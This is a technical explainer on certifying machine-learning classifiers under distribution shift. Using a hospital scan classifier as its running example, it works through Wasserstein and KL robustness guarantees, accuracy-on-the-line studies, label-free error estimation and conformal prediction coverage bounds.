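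The method requires finding the adversary's best move. For networks built from the popular ReLU unit, which is not smooth, this is computationally intractable in general. With smooth units and a large enough penalty on the adversary's moves, each search has a single peak and is easy. A large penalty corresponds to a small ρ, so Sinha and colleagues claim only "small to moderate" robustness.

They tested the certificate on MNIST's handwritten digits and on artificial data. It stayed above the estimated worst-case loss and was almost exact near the level of robustness achieved in training. But their plots leave out the sampling error term, and they concede that the full bounds may be too large to use where security is critical. On MNIST, the function being searched had a single peak for only 98% of the training cases, so the search is not guaranteed to find the worst change for the other 2%.

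### Adding noise on purpose

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid using the network's Lipschitz constant, which they say becomes extremely large for deep networks. They make the classifier less sensitive by changing each image at random before passing it to the network. If two images are close together, their randomized versions overlap heavily, so the classifier's chance of being right must be similar for both.

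Let ψ(d) be a limit on how distinguishable the noisy versions of two images are when the images are a distance d apart. If ψ is concave, the accuracy of the randomised classifier falls by at most ψ(ε) on any distribution within a Wasserstein distance ε of the original. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ,

$$\psi(\varepsilon)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

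where erf is the error function from statistics. If the hospital's classifier still has a 5% error with the noise added, it has 5 percentage points to spare, and the formula certifies an average change of up to about σ/8. More noise gives a larger radius per point of spare accuracy, but it also uses up accuracy. If doubling σ raised the test error to 8%, the certified change would fall to about a tenth of the original σ.

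Kumar and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with changes of colour, hue, brightness and saturation. Computing a certificate from 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. One version of the method picks a single colour channel at random and certifies an accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size, because the randomisation discards the information that such a shift alters. A conference version appeared as *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (2023).

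The proof makes no assumptions about the network, but it restricts the shift strongly. It sets the distance between two cases with different correct answers to infinity, so every case must keep its answer when its image changes. Even a rise in urgent scans from 10% to 11% is then an infinite shift, because some cases would have to change their answer. Sinha and colleagues use the same convention when they let only the inputs shift. These guarantees therefore cover new images only if the mix of classes stays the same. The KL guarantees allow a new mix but don't cover new images, so neither kind covers a hospital that changes its scanners and its patients at the same time.

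Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that distances fixed in advance may not suit more complicated shifts, such as changes in weather or facial expression. They certified colour changes because a three-parameter formula describes them, but a hospital may have no such formula for the difference between two scanners.

### The radius around one scan

Many robustness certificates apply to a single prediction. A certified radius of 2 units around a scan means that the classifier gives the same answer for every image less than 2 units away. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, point out that this answer may be wrong. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image has an infinite radius around each one.

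Certified radii are more useful when combined with labelled test scans. Suppose the model misreads 5% of test scans and reads another 5% correctly but with a certified radius below 2 units. If every deployment scan is a test scan moved by less than 2 units, and its correct answer is unchanged, the error rate is at most 10%. The 2 units are then a safety margin for that set of shifts.

The margin is much smaller if the limit applies only to the average movement, because a shift could move the fragile scans and leave the rest where they are. If the most fragile 5% of scans have an average radius of 1 unit, moving only those scans could use up the hospital's slack with an average movement of 0.05 units over all scans.

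A certified radius around an image from a new kind of scanner does not protect against misclassification, because the classifier's prediction for that image is not known to be correct. The classifier could misread every scan from the new scanner and still have a large certified radius around each one.

Balcan and colleagues propose a stronger "reliability radius", within which the prediction is guaranteed to be correct. Their learner considers every rule in a chosen class that fits all the training data, and it gives a guarantee only where these rules agree. If the true rule is in the class, it is one of these rules, so the answer they agree on is right, whatever the new distribution of inputs. But if the class contains both the good world's rule and the bad world's rule, which disagree on the new scanner, the learner gives no guarantee there.

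The guarantee depends mainly on the assumption that the true rule is in the class. Radiologists sometimes disagree about the same scan, so there may be no rule that fits all the labels. Balcan and colleagues show that their results can extend to that case, but someone still has to choose the class. If it leaves out the bad world, the method will certify the new scanner even if the bad world is real.

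### Margins along named directions

If the worst shift of any kind is too pessimistic, users can specify the changes they expect. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020), the user chooses which variables may change, which must keep the same distribution, and a proportion of the population. The method then finds the subpopulation of that size on which the model performs worst. A hospital could let the type of machine vary while keeping the distribution of ages fixed, so that the method wouldn't just pick out the oldest patients.

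If everything may change and the proportion is one half, the worst half of the hospital's test scans contains all the errors. The error rate in that half is 10%, twice the overall rate, which matches the naive margin of 2. Allowing fewer variables to change weakens the adversary and gives a more useful answer. If the method finds a subpopulation where the model performs poorly, the developer can improve the model there or report the finding in a "warning label" for users.

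*Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) describes a shift with a few parameters, δ, that alter chosen conditional distributions. In one of its examples, the shift changes how often doctors order a test for patients of a given age. One parameter could raise the rate for everyone, and a second could make the increase depend on age. The user has to model only the conditional distributions that shift, which is much easier than modelling whole images. For a yes-or-no variable, δ can be a change in the log-odds. Raising the hospital's share of urgent scans from 10% to 60% increases the log-odds by 2.6, so the classifier's margin in that direction is 2.6.

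Safety margins for two separate shifts don't automatically cover both shifts happening together. Suppose the error rises from 5% to 10% when either the share of urgent scans or the share of portable machines reaches its limit, and that both effects are linear and add up. If each share rises by 60% of the increase that would take it to its limit, each adds 3 percentage points and the error is 11%. To get one number that covers both, the hospital has to decide how much of one change is equivalent to a given amount of the other.

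*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) makes that decision explicit for two broad kinds of change, corrupted data and a changed mix of subpopulations. Its criterion penalizes each with a weight, θ₁ for corruption and θ₂ for changes in the mix. If one weight is infinite, only the other kind of change remains. If both are finite, the worst shift can include some of each, which neither the KL nor the Wasserstein guarantees allow. But the user has to choose the weights, and changing them can reverse which of two models looks more stable. The paper's toy example, a logistic regression that separates two clouds of points, sets θ₁ to 1 and θ₂ to 0.25, but a hospital would have to justify its own values.

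### Is the real shift inside the set?

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) argues that the stability measure is easier to interpret than its rivals, because the user chooses a tolerable loss instead of a plausible size of shift. Namkoong and colleagues say that people are typically unable to reason on the scale of distribution shifts. That is a good reason to use the measure for comparing models, but certification still requires someone to reason on that scale once the measure has been computed. The hospital can easily say that it tolerates a 10% error, but if the result is 0.021, somebody has to judge whether the real shift will be smaller.

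Such judgements are sometimes possible. Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach to the debate over smoking and lung cancer. Sceptics suggested that a hidden factor, such as a hormone, might explain the link, so researchers calculated how strong that factor would have to be. The required strength was so extreme that the objection was no longer convincing. A stability margin can be persuasive in the same way when it is very large and people understand the variables, but it is less persuasive when it is moderate, as it is for the hospital.

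When the shift set involves only a few recorded variables, the hospital can check much of it by counting. For example, the classifier with a 25% error on a fifth of patients is safe as long as those patients make up less than 40% of the total. If they are 300 of the first 1,000 patients in deployment, the 95% interval for their share is about 27% to 33%, well below the limit. However, counting can't show that the error within the group is still 25%. If it rose to 35%, the overall error would be above 10% even with a share of only 30%. The hospital would need labelled scans from deployment to detect this.

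Transport guarantees need an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance. Gokavarapu and colleagues calculate this distance exactly for two samples of a single measurement by sorting both and pairing them off. They note that a claim about the underlying populations also needs a bound on the sampling error, which depends on the number of dimensions. For whole images the estimate converges very slowly, so a hospital would probably have to summarise its scans by a few features and argue that their other features don't matter. The hospital also couldn't confirm from unlabelled images that the correct answers meet the proof's assumptions.

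Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, try to make the set of shifts more realistic. They train generative models, programs that produce artificial data, to define the set instead of specifying it by hand, then verify the network against what these models can produce. This may well describe a blurred scan better than a distance in pixels does. But the hospital would then have to ask whether the generative model covers the next scanner, since the model can only have learned from scanners with existing data.

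The remaining option is to use the manufacturer's record at earlier sites, as with the 20 scanner changes. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar sites are inside the declared set, the manufacturer would need a record of 59 sites, all inside it. A hospital with an unusual patient population, or the first buyer of a new scanner, couldn't rely on that record.

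## Does accuracy on one distribution predict accuracy on another?

Guarantees for a shift set help only if somebody can say what may change. A hospital could instead rely on experience. If models with low test error have usually done well on new data, it might expect its own classifier to do so too. Researchers have examined this by testing many models on two datasets, one from the test distribution and one from somewhere else. They often find that accuracy on one is closely related to accuracy on the other, but this is a pattern across many models, and the hospital's classifier may not follow it.

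### A copy of the test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They tried to avoid any shift by repeating the original procedures, with the same image sources and the same instructions to labellers. Every model's accuracy fell on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

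One CIFAR-10 network's error rose from 4.1% on the original test set to 10.3% on a new one that researchers had matched to the original as closely as they could. With the hospital's limit of 10%, the network's naive margin of 2.4 would not have been enough.

Chance can't explain the drop on ImageNet, because 10,000 new images fix each accuracy to within about one percentage point. The newest models' lead over older ones also grew on the new images. It should have shrunk if the drop came from overuse of the original test sets, which researchers had been tuning models on for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, they got the original ImageNet accuracies back almost exactly. A hospital's test error could similarly depend on who decided which scans were clear enough to include.

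The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line summarises the CIFAR-10 results well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.69\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 72.7\%$$

On this line, a test error of 5% corresponds to an error of about 12% under the shift. Keeping the error under the shift within 10% requires a test error of at most 3.7%, or a naive margin of 2.7. If every model were exactly on the line, 2.7 would be a valid threshold for this one shift. But the line for ImageNet has a slope of 1.11 and a different intercept, so the threshold doesn't apply to other shifts.

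### Straight lines on a stretched scale

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for such lines in many more settings. They trained models on one dataset, measured each model's accuracy on test data from the same source and on shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. They tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks.

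They stretched both axes with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used for the reliability index. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1, 95% into 1.64 and 97.7% into 2. On this scale, going from 95% to 97.7% is as large a step as going from 74% to 84%. The fitted line is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P) + b$$

where the shifted data come from Q. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data usually moved it along the line, not off it.

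A simple theoretical model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose the inputs of the two classes form round Gaussian clouds centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ in each of d dimensions. For a linear classifier with weights θ, Φ⁻¹(acc_P) is then θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). Now let the shift multiply the distance between the clouds by α, multiply their spread by γ, and move their centres by an amount β in a random direction Δ. The same calculation gives

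$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term gives the line, whose slope α/γ is the same for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but a random direction has a component along θ of only about 1/√d, or 0.003 in the 100,000 dimensions that Miller and colleagues simulated. With their slope of 0.7, a test error of 5% becomes 12.5% after the shift.

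The second term is small only because Δ is independent of θ. If the shift acts on the features that a classifier relies on, that term can be as large as β/(γσ), and classifiers with equal test accuracy can differ widely in accuracy after the shift. Miller and colleagues mention this for an adversary who picks the direction of the shift after seeing the models. It could also happen without an adversary, for example if a new scanner removed a feature that the classifier had learned to use.

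### From a line to a limit

Miller and colleagues measure each line's fit with R², the share of the variance in transformed deployment accuracy that the line explains. R² compares the scatter around the line with the spread of the whole pool, which includes very good and very bad models. Even an R² of 0.98 therefore does not guarantee that the scatter is small enough for the hospital's purposes near its limit.

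Suppose the transformed accuracies on the shifted data have a standard deviation of 0.5 across the pool, and departures from the line are normally distributed. The last column of the table shows how low the error predicted by the line would then have to be for 95% confidence that a model's actual error is at most 10%.

| Shifted data | R² | Predicted error needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replica of the CIFAR-10 test | 0.997 | 9.2% |
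| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 | 8.3% |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras, pre-trained models | 0.881 | 5.9% |
| The same photos, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 | 2.9% |

A very good fit uses up little of the hospital's allowed error, whereas a mediocre one uses up most of it. The 95% figure also holds only if the hospital's classifier is like a random draw from the pool. If its manufacturer trained it in an unusual way, the scatter of the other models is weak evidence of how it will perform.

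Fitting the line requires labelled cases from Q, and a hospital that had them could test its own classifier directly. The line would save work only later, for example when the manufacturer releases a new version of the classifier for use on the same patients.

Choosing between products requires much less information. A hospital that knows only that the line slopes upward, not how steeply, should buy the product with the lower test error. Accuracy on the line is therefore good evidence for using test error to rank models, but it doesn't put an upper limit on the top-ranked model's error.

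### One test score, many outcomes

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where the two accuracies don't follow a precise line, and one of these, Camelyon17, resembles the hospital's situation. Camelyon17 is a collection of breast tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to identify which images contain tumour tissue. The shifted data come from a hospital not used in training, where the staining and imaging differ. Models that scored 95% in testing scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at the new hospital. Much of this variation remained after averaging over ten training runs per model. Randomly altering the training images reduced it substantially but didn't eliminate it.

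A model with a test error of 5% could have an error of 5% or 50% at the next hospital. Researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the test score don't determine which of several rules a model learns. These rules agree on the test data but disagree elsewhere. Which one the model learns can depend on small, arbitrary details of training, such as the random numbers that set a network's initial parameters.

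Many different rules can fit the same set of medical images. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs that relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Suppose the hospital's classifier relies on surgical drains in the same way. Three quarters of the urgent test scans show a drain, and the classifier misses 2% of those and 50% of the rest, which gives the 14% miss rate assumed at the start. In use, scans arrive before treatment and show no drains, so the classifier misses half of all urgent scans. If it still wrongly flags 4% of non-urgent scans, its overall error is 8.6%, which remains within the limit.

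The problem also occurs with text. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by McCoy and colleagues that tested how well BERT, a language model, judges whether one sentence follows from another. Copies that differed only in their random seed scored about the same on the usual test but varied widely on HANS, a test designed to catch shortcuts.

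### When a better score goes with a worse model

Teney and colleagues found cases where higher test accuracy goes with lower accuracy after the shift. They took ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. For almost every network, longer training raised test accuracy a little but lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern became much clearer when they added 24,000 models trained by a method that pushes each model to use different features.

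Teney and colleagues convincingly explain why earlier studies missed this. When they plotted only the ordinary models with ten passes of training, with all ten groups together, the points formed a vertical band and the downward trends were no longer visible. An earlier study that had found no such trade-off had a similar plot. The ordinary models also showed the trend, over a narrow range of test accuracy, so it was not limited to the 24,000 deliberately varied models, most of which nobody would probably deploy. The team also found inverse relationships, to differing extents, on four of five other datasets, using only standard training methods. In such cases, a developer who keeps the version with the best test score discards the versions that would do best in use.

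*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a combination of conditions under which models that are more accurate on one distribution are less accurate on another. One is label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data. Another is a large number of nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the correct answer. The model uses these features to memorise the wrong labels, and a shift in those features then disrupts its answers.

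In one experiment, researchers trained more than 400 networks to recognise what satellite images show, using data in which the region of the world was correlated with the label. When they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained until the networks fitted every training label, higher test accuracy went with lower accuracy on the shifted data. The relationship was positive without the corruption, and weaker but still positive when labels were corrupted but the networks hadn't fitted them all.

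Their theorem covers a linear classifier that uses k nuisance features. Its weights on them have sizes between τ and M, the shift pushes these features against the classifier by at least γ on average, and σ measures how much the push varies. If C is the highest score that the classifier gives to any case in the positive class, and C is at most kτγ, then each correctly classified case in that class is misread after the shift with a probability of at least

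$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

Suppose every weight is 0.1, γ is 0.5, and σ and C are both 1. The probability is then at least 34% with 30 nuisance features and over 99.9% with 100. Each feature has little influence, but their effects add up. More training data can make this worse because, at a constant rate of label noise, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets raised test accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift.

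A noise level of one half is far above what a hospital should expect from its radiologists. In a second experiment with coloured digits, the relationship stayed positive at low noise and reversed only at higher levels. The result is probably a better reason to check labels and stop training early than to expect a reversal in an ordinary medical dataset.

### Are the benchmarks too easy?

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks often produce upward-sloping lines because their shifts fail to expose harmful shortcuts, so the lines may not show that such shortcuts are rare. A benchmark can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut only if the shortcut misleads the model in the shifted data. If chest tubes indicate a collapsed lung just as well at the second hospital, a model that looks for tubes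 will do well at both. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes such a model, and show that accuracy on the original and shifted data should not then have a strong positive correlation. They found this correlation in many of the datasets they audited from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections.

That argument doesn't settle the matter, because the benchmarks might represent real shifts fairly. In a later paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked inside the shifted datasets using OODSelect, a method that searches for examples that models with high test accuracy tend to get wrong. Salaudeen trained thousands of models for this, according to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. They found subsets, sometimes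 more than half of the shifted data, on which models with higher test accuracy were less accurate.

Some examples of this kind would turn up by chance in any large dataset, but the finding is important because the subsets were large and their members had something recognisable in common. Averages can easily hide poor accuracy on such a group. Suppose that after the shift, model A gets 92% of ordinary scans and 50% of scans from portable machines right, while model B gets 84% and 70%. If a fifth of the scans are portable, A has an overall accuracy of 83.6% and B has 81.2%. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy would choose A, even though it is less accurate on portable scans.

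Benchmarks that do contain harmful shortcuts don't rank training methods consistently either. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. They advise practitioners to rely on the benchmark most similar to their own problem, which is sensible but requires someone to judge the similarity.

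*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that a language model's scores on shifted datasets reflect how it is likely to fail in use. The paper compares such scores with specific, documented failures of question-answering systems. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen and Koyejo also found spurious correlations to be a concern in a collection of about 2 million comments from news sites.

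It is less clear what counts as a shift for models pre-trained on huge collections of web data. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, may have been trained on pictures much like the "new" ones in a benchmark. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the domains within standard benchmarks were not well separated, and suggests that these benchmarks are too easy for large models, possibly because of contamination from pre-training data. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) sorted benchmark images by how well the pre-trained model already matched them with their class names. Some methods beat a model trained on the target domain when tested on well-matched images. All methods did poorly on poorly matched images, and recent methods were no better than older ones.

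A pre-trained model may be accurate on "shifted" data only because it was trained on similar data. A manufacturer that built its classifier on someone else's pre-trained model may not know what data that model was trained on, so it can't easily tell whether data from a new scanner are unlike the training data.

### Estimating the error without labels

Several methods estimate a particular model's deployment error from unlabelled deployment cases, which is closer to what certification requires. They all have to make assumptions about the shift, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with both low and high error.

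Garg and colleagues propose an estimator called average thresholded confidence, which uses the model's stated confidence. It sets a threshold so that the share of test cases below it equals the test error. The share of deployment cases below that threshold is then the estimated deployment error. For the hospital, where the test error is 5%, the threshold might be 0.8. If 12% of deployment scans have a confidence below 0.8, the estimated error is 12%. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, the estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. But if the classifier is very confident about every scan from the new scanner, which supplies 40% of the total, the estimate is 0.6 × 5% = 3%, even in the bad world, where the true error is 43%.

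In *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024) use a threshold to decide whether to accept each prediction. They average the model's outputs over correct predictions for each class, and accept a new prediction only if its output is closer to the class average than that of every known mistake. If 50 known mistakes set the threshold for a class, another mistake from the same distribution has about a 1 in 51 chance of being accepted. This chance has no guaranteed limit after a shift. The datasets they used, MNIST and CIFAR-10, do not test the method under shift because their test images resemble their training images.

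SafeML is a family of methods that detect changes in the data without examining the model. They collect a batch of inputs during operation, measure its statistical distance from the training data, and raise a warning if the distance exceeds a threshold. One such distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution curves of the two datasets. In *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023) used statistical distance to estimate the error rate. They built batches of traffic-sign images with a growing share of unsuitable images and fitted a curve relating distance to error.

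With one of their distance measures, a logarithmic curve predicted the error rate with an R² of 0.81, and an S-shaped curve with an R² of 0.62. They designed the batches to cover all error rates evenly, so an R² of 0.81 implies that predictions typically miss by about 13 percentage points. They also report a root-mean-square error of 0.33, which would be even worse if it is on the same scale. A 13-point miss is small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but too large to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one. The curve also depends on the corruptions used to fit it, and another kind of shift could produce the same distance with a very different error rate.

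*StaDRe and StaDRo* (Akram, Ambekar and colleagues, 2022) uses SafeML distances in a ratio much like a safety margin. It divides the distance between new data and the training data by the distance at which a fitted curve reaches the worst acceptable error. A ratio of at most 1 counts as robust. Because both distances are in the same unit, this ratio avoids the main defect of the headroom ratio.

Akram and colleagues tested the ratio on forecasts of share prices. It correctly indicated whether the forecasts failed in all 24 successive periods across two shares, Google and JP Morgan. However, they seem to have fitted the curve to the same periods, and they had excluded shares whose data showed no shift. The ratio also didn't reliably track the size of the error. For JP Morgan, one period had a ratio of 0.68 and an error of 7.16, while another had a ratio of 0.81 and an error of 3.28. The error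 limit was 8.5, so the period with the lower, apparently safer ratio was much closer to failing.

### What disagreement between models can prove

Two classifiers can be compared on deployment scans without any labels. Suppose they disagree on a share d of the scans and are both wrong on a share b. When there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so their error rates satisfy

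$$R_Q(h_1)+R_Q(h_2)=d+2b$$

If two classifiers disagree on 24% of scans, their average error is at least 12%, so at least one of them exceeds the hospital's limit. This holds under any shift. But agreement doesn't show that both are within the limit, because b can't be measured without labels. For example, two classifiers that had both learned to look for drains would agree on almost every scan, even if many of their answers were wrong.

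Baek and colleagues, whose work Sanyal and colleagues summarise, found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows a line as well, so agreement on the test data predicts agreement on shifted data. If this line has nearly the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy, a developer can fit it without deployment labels and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted data. If the agreement line had a slope of 0.7 and passed through the origin of the probit scale, the hospital's estimated error would be 12.5%. The method needs a collection of models, and it fails where accuracy doesn't follow a line, as on Camelyon17.

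A method based on "disagreement discrepancy" aims for an upper bound on one model instead. It searches for a rival classifier h′ that agrees with the hospital's classifier h on test scans but disagrees with it as often as possible in deployment. If the rival were the true rule, disagreeing with it would mean being wrong, so the increase in disagreement would be exactly the increase in error. Provided that the true rule is among the rivals searched,

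$$R_Q(h)\le R_P(h)+\max_{h'}\big[\text{dis}_Q(h,h')-\text{dis}_P(h,h')\big]$$

where dis is the share of cases on which the two classifiers disagree.

If the search allows any rival, one will agree with h on every familiar scan and disagree on every scan from the new scanner. The bound is then 5% + 40% = 45%, close to the 43% of the bad world and too high to support approval. If the search covers only simple rules built on the classifier's own internal features, the worst rival might disagree on a tenth of the new scanner's images. The bound becomes 5% + 4% = 9%, and the hospital could approve the classifier. In the bad world that approval would be a mistake, because the true rule is not among those searched. The computer may also fail to find the worst rival, which makes the bound too low even when the search includes the true rule.

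## Does conformal prediction keep its guarantee when the data change?

Conformal prediction lets the classifier return a set of answers for each scan instead of a single one. As long as new scans come from the same distribution as the old ones, the set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with a probability chosen in advance, called the coverage. A hospital that tolerates a 10% error rate could therefore choose 90% coverage. The guarantee does not depend on how accurate the model is.

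### Building the sets

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and some labelled calibration cases that were not used to train it. Suppose the hospital has 999 calibration scans and wants 90% coverage.

It starts by giving each calibration scan a score that is high when the classifier considered the correct answer unlikely. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. If the classifier put the chance of "urgent" at 80%, the score is 0.2 if the scan was urgent and 0.8 if it wasn't. The hospital then sorts the 999 scores and takes the 900th smallest as its threshold q. For a new scan x, it calculates the score s(x, y) that each possible answer y would have if it were correct, and keeps the answers that score no more than q:

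$$C(x)=\{y : s(x,y)\le q\}$$

With n calibration cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. If that rank is larger than n, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set contains every possible answer. With a 90% coverage target, this happens when there are eight or fewer calibration cases.

The proof starts with the 999 calibration scores and the score that the new scan has with its correct answer. If the 1,000 scans are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, which is exactly when the set contains the correct answer. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives the general result that coverage is at least 1 − α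 and, without ties, exceeds this by at most 1/(n + 1).

Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. But if the new scan comes from a different distribution, its position at the end of the sequence carries information, so the proof fails.

For the hospital's classifier, a set can contain one answer, both or neither. With the score above, the correct answer scores more than 0.5 only when the classifier is wrong, which happens for 5% of scans. A 95% target therefore gives a threshold of about 0.5 and roughly one answer per scan, as the classifier already did. A 90% target lowers the threshold and leaves some sets empty, while a 98% target raises it, so some sets contain both answers.

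### What the average hides

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. A hospital has only one calibration set, so by chance its threshold may cover less than 90% of new cases. With 999 calibration scans, the true coverage will be between about 88% and 92% in 95% of calibrations. With 99 scans, the range is about 83% to 95%. A hospital with 999 scans that wants 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage can set its threshold at roughly the 915th smallest score instead of the 900th.

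Average coverage can also hide differences between groups. Suppose coverage is 95% for four fifths of patients and 70% for the rest. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the hospital has met its target, although the prediction sets miss the correct answer for 30% of the second group. If the two groups later become equal in size, average coverage falls to 82.5%, even though nothing has changed within either group.

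*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also warns that average coverage does not imply coverage for subgroups. Coverage of 90% at every possible input would be ideal, but Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that, for a numerical outcome, any method achieving this for all data distributions must return intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input.

Calibrating separately for each of a few named groups can guarantee coverage for each one. If 200 of the 999 calibration scans come from the difficult group, they are enough to set a threshold for it. Prediction sets for those patients will be larger, but both groups will have 90% coverage, and so will any mixture of them. This is probably the best protection against a changing mix of patients, if someone has identified the groups and has labelled cases from each.

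### How much coverage can a shift remove?

When the data distribution shifts from P to Q, coverage can fall by at most the total variation distance between them. Once the threshold is fixed, so is the collection of pairs (X, Y) for which the prediction set contains Y. Coverage is the probability of that collection, and the distance limits how much the probability of any collection can differ between P and Q. So if coverage is 90% under P and the distance is 0.08, coverage under Q is at least 82%.

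*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this bound for a method that decides when an optimisation program can stop searching. It also gives a version for the user's particular calibration set, which subtracts another term for sampling error. With 999 cases and 95% confidence, that term is 4.3 percentage points, so the guarantee falls from 82% to about 78%.

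The bound is often pessimistic. When the difficult group grew from a fifth of patients to half, the distance was 0.3, so the bound guaranteed only 60% coverage, but actual coverage was 82.5%. The bound is much closer to coverage in the example of the new scanner that supplies 40% of scans. It guarantees 50% coverage, and coverage would be 54% if the sets missed the correct answer for all of those scans and kept 90% coverage for the others.

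*C-GRPO* (2026) tested a similar bound on a language model calibrated for 88% coverage on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Measured coverage stayed well above the bound even on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. This is reassuring about the model but gives little evidence that the bound is useful for planning, because coverage can easily exceed a bound that becomes very low under a large shift.

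These calculations assume a single change from P to Q. If data drift continuously, the calibration cases don't share one distribution P. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a bound that allows every case to have its own distribution and lets the cases depend on one another. Let Z be the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the new case and the i-th one swapped. R(Z) is the list of scores for the sequence. The user gives each calibration case a weight w_i between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and uses a weighted version of the threshold. Then

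$$\Pr(Y\in C(X))\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\, d_{TV}\big(R(Z),R(Z^i)\big),\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}$$

where d_TV is the total variation distance. With all weights equal to 1, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

For a single shift from P to Q, the simple bound can be better than Barber and colleagues' general bound. If the cases are independent and the distance from P to Q is 0.08, each swap can produce a distance of up to 0.15, so the general bound guarantees only about 75% coverage instead of 82%. The general bound is more useful for other patterns, such as an outcome with a probability of 51% on odd-numbered cases and 49% on even-numbered ones. This alternation is unmistakable in a long enough sequence, so the data are far from exchangeable, but swapping two cases hardly changes the sequence's distribution, and the general bound still guarantees 86%.

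The bound also measures the distance between scores rather than between images. A new scanner may change every pixel without reducing coverage, as long as the joint distribution of the scores stays the same. But the hospital can't check this without labels, because the score of a deployment scan depends on its correct answer.

Giving recent cases more weight helps with drift, because they usually resemble the next case more than old ones do. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also recommends this. If each case gets 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, and the distribution changed suddenly k cases ago, coverage falls by at most 0.99^k. That limit is about 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300.

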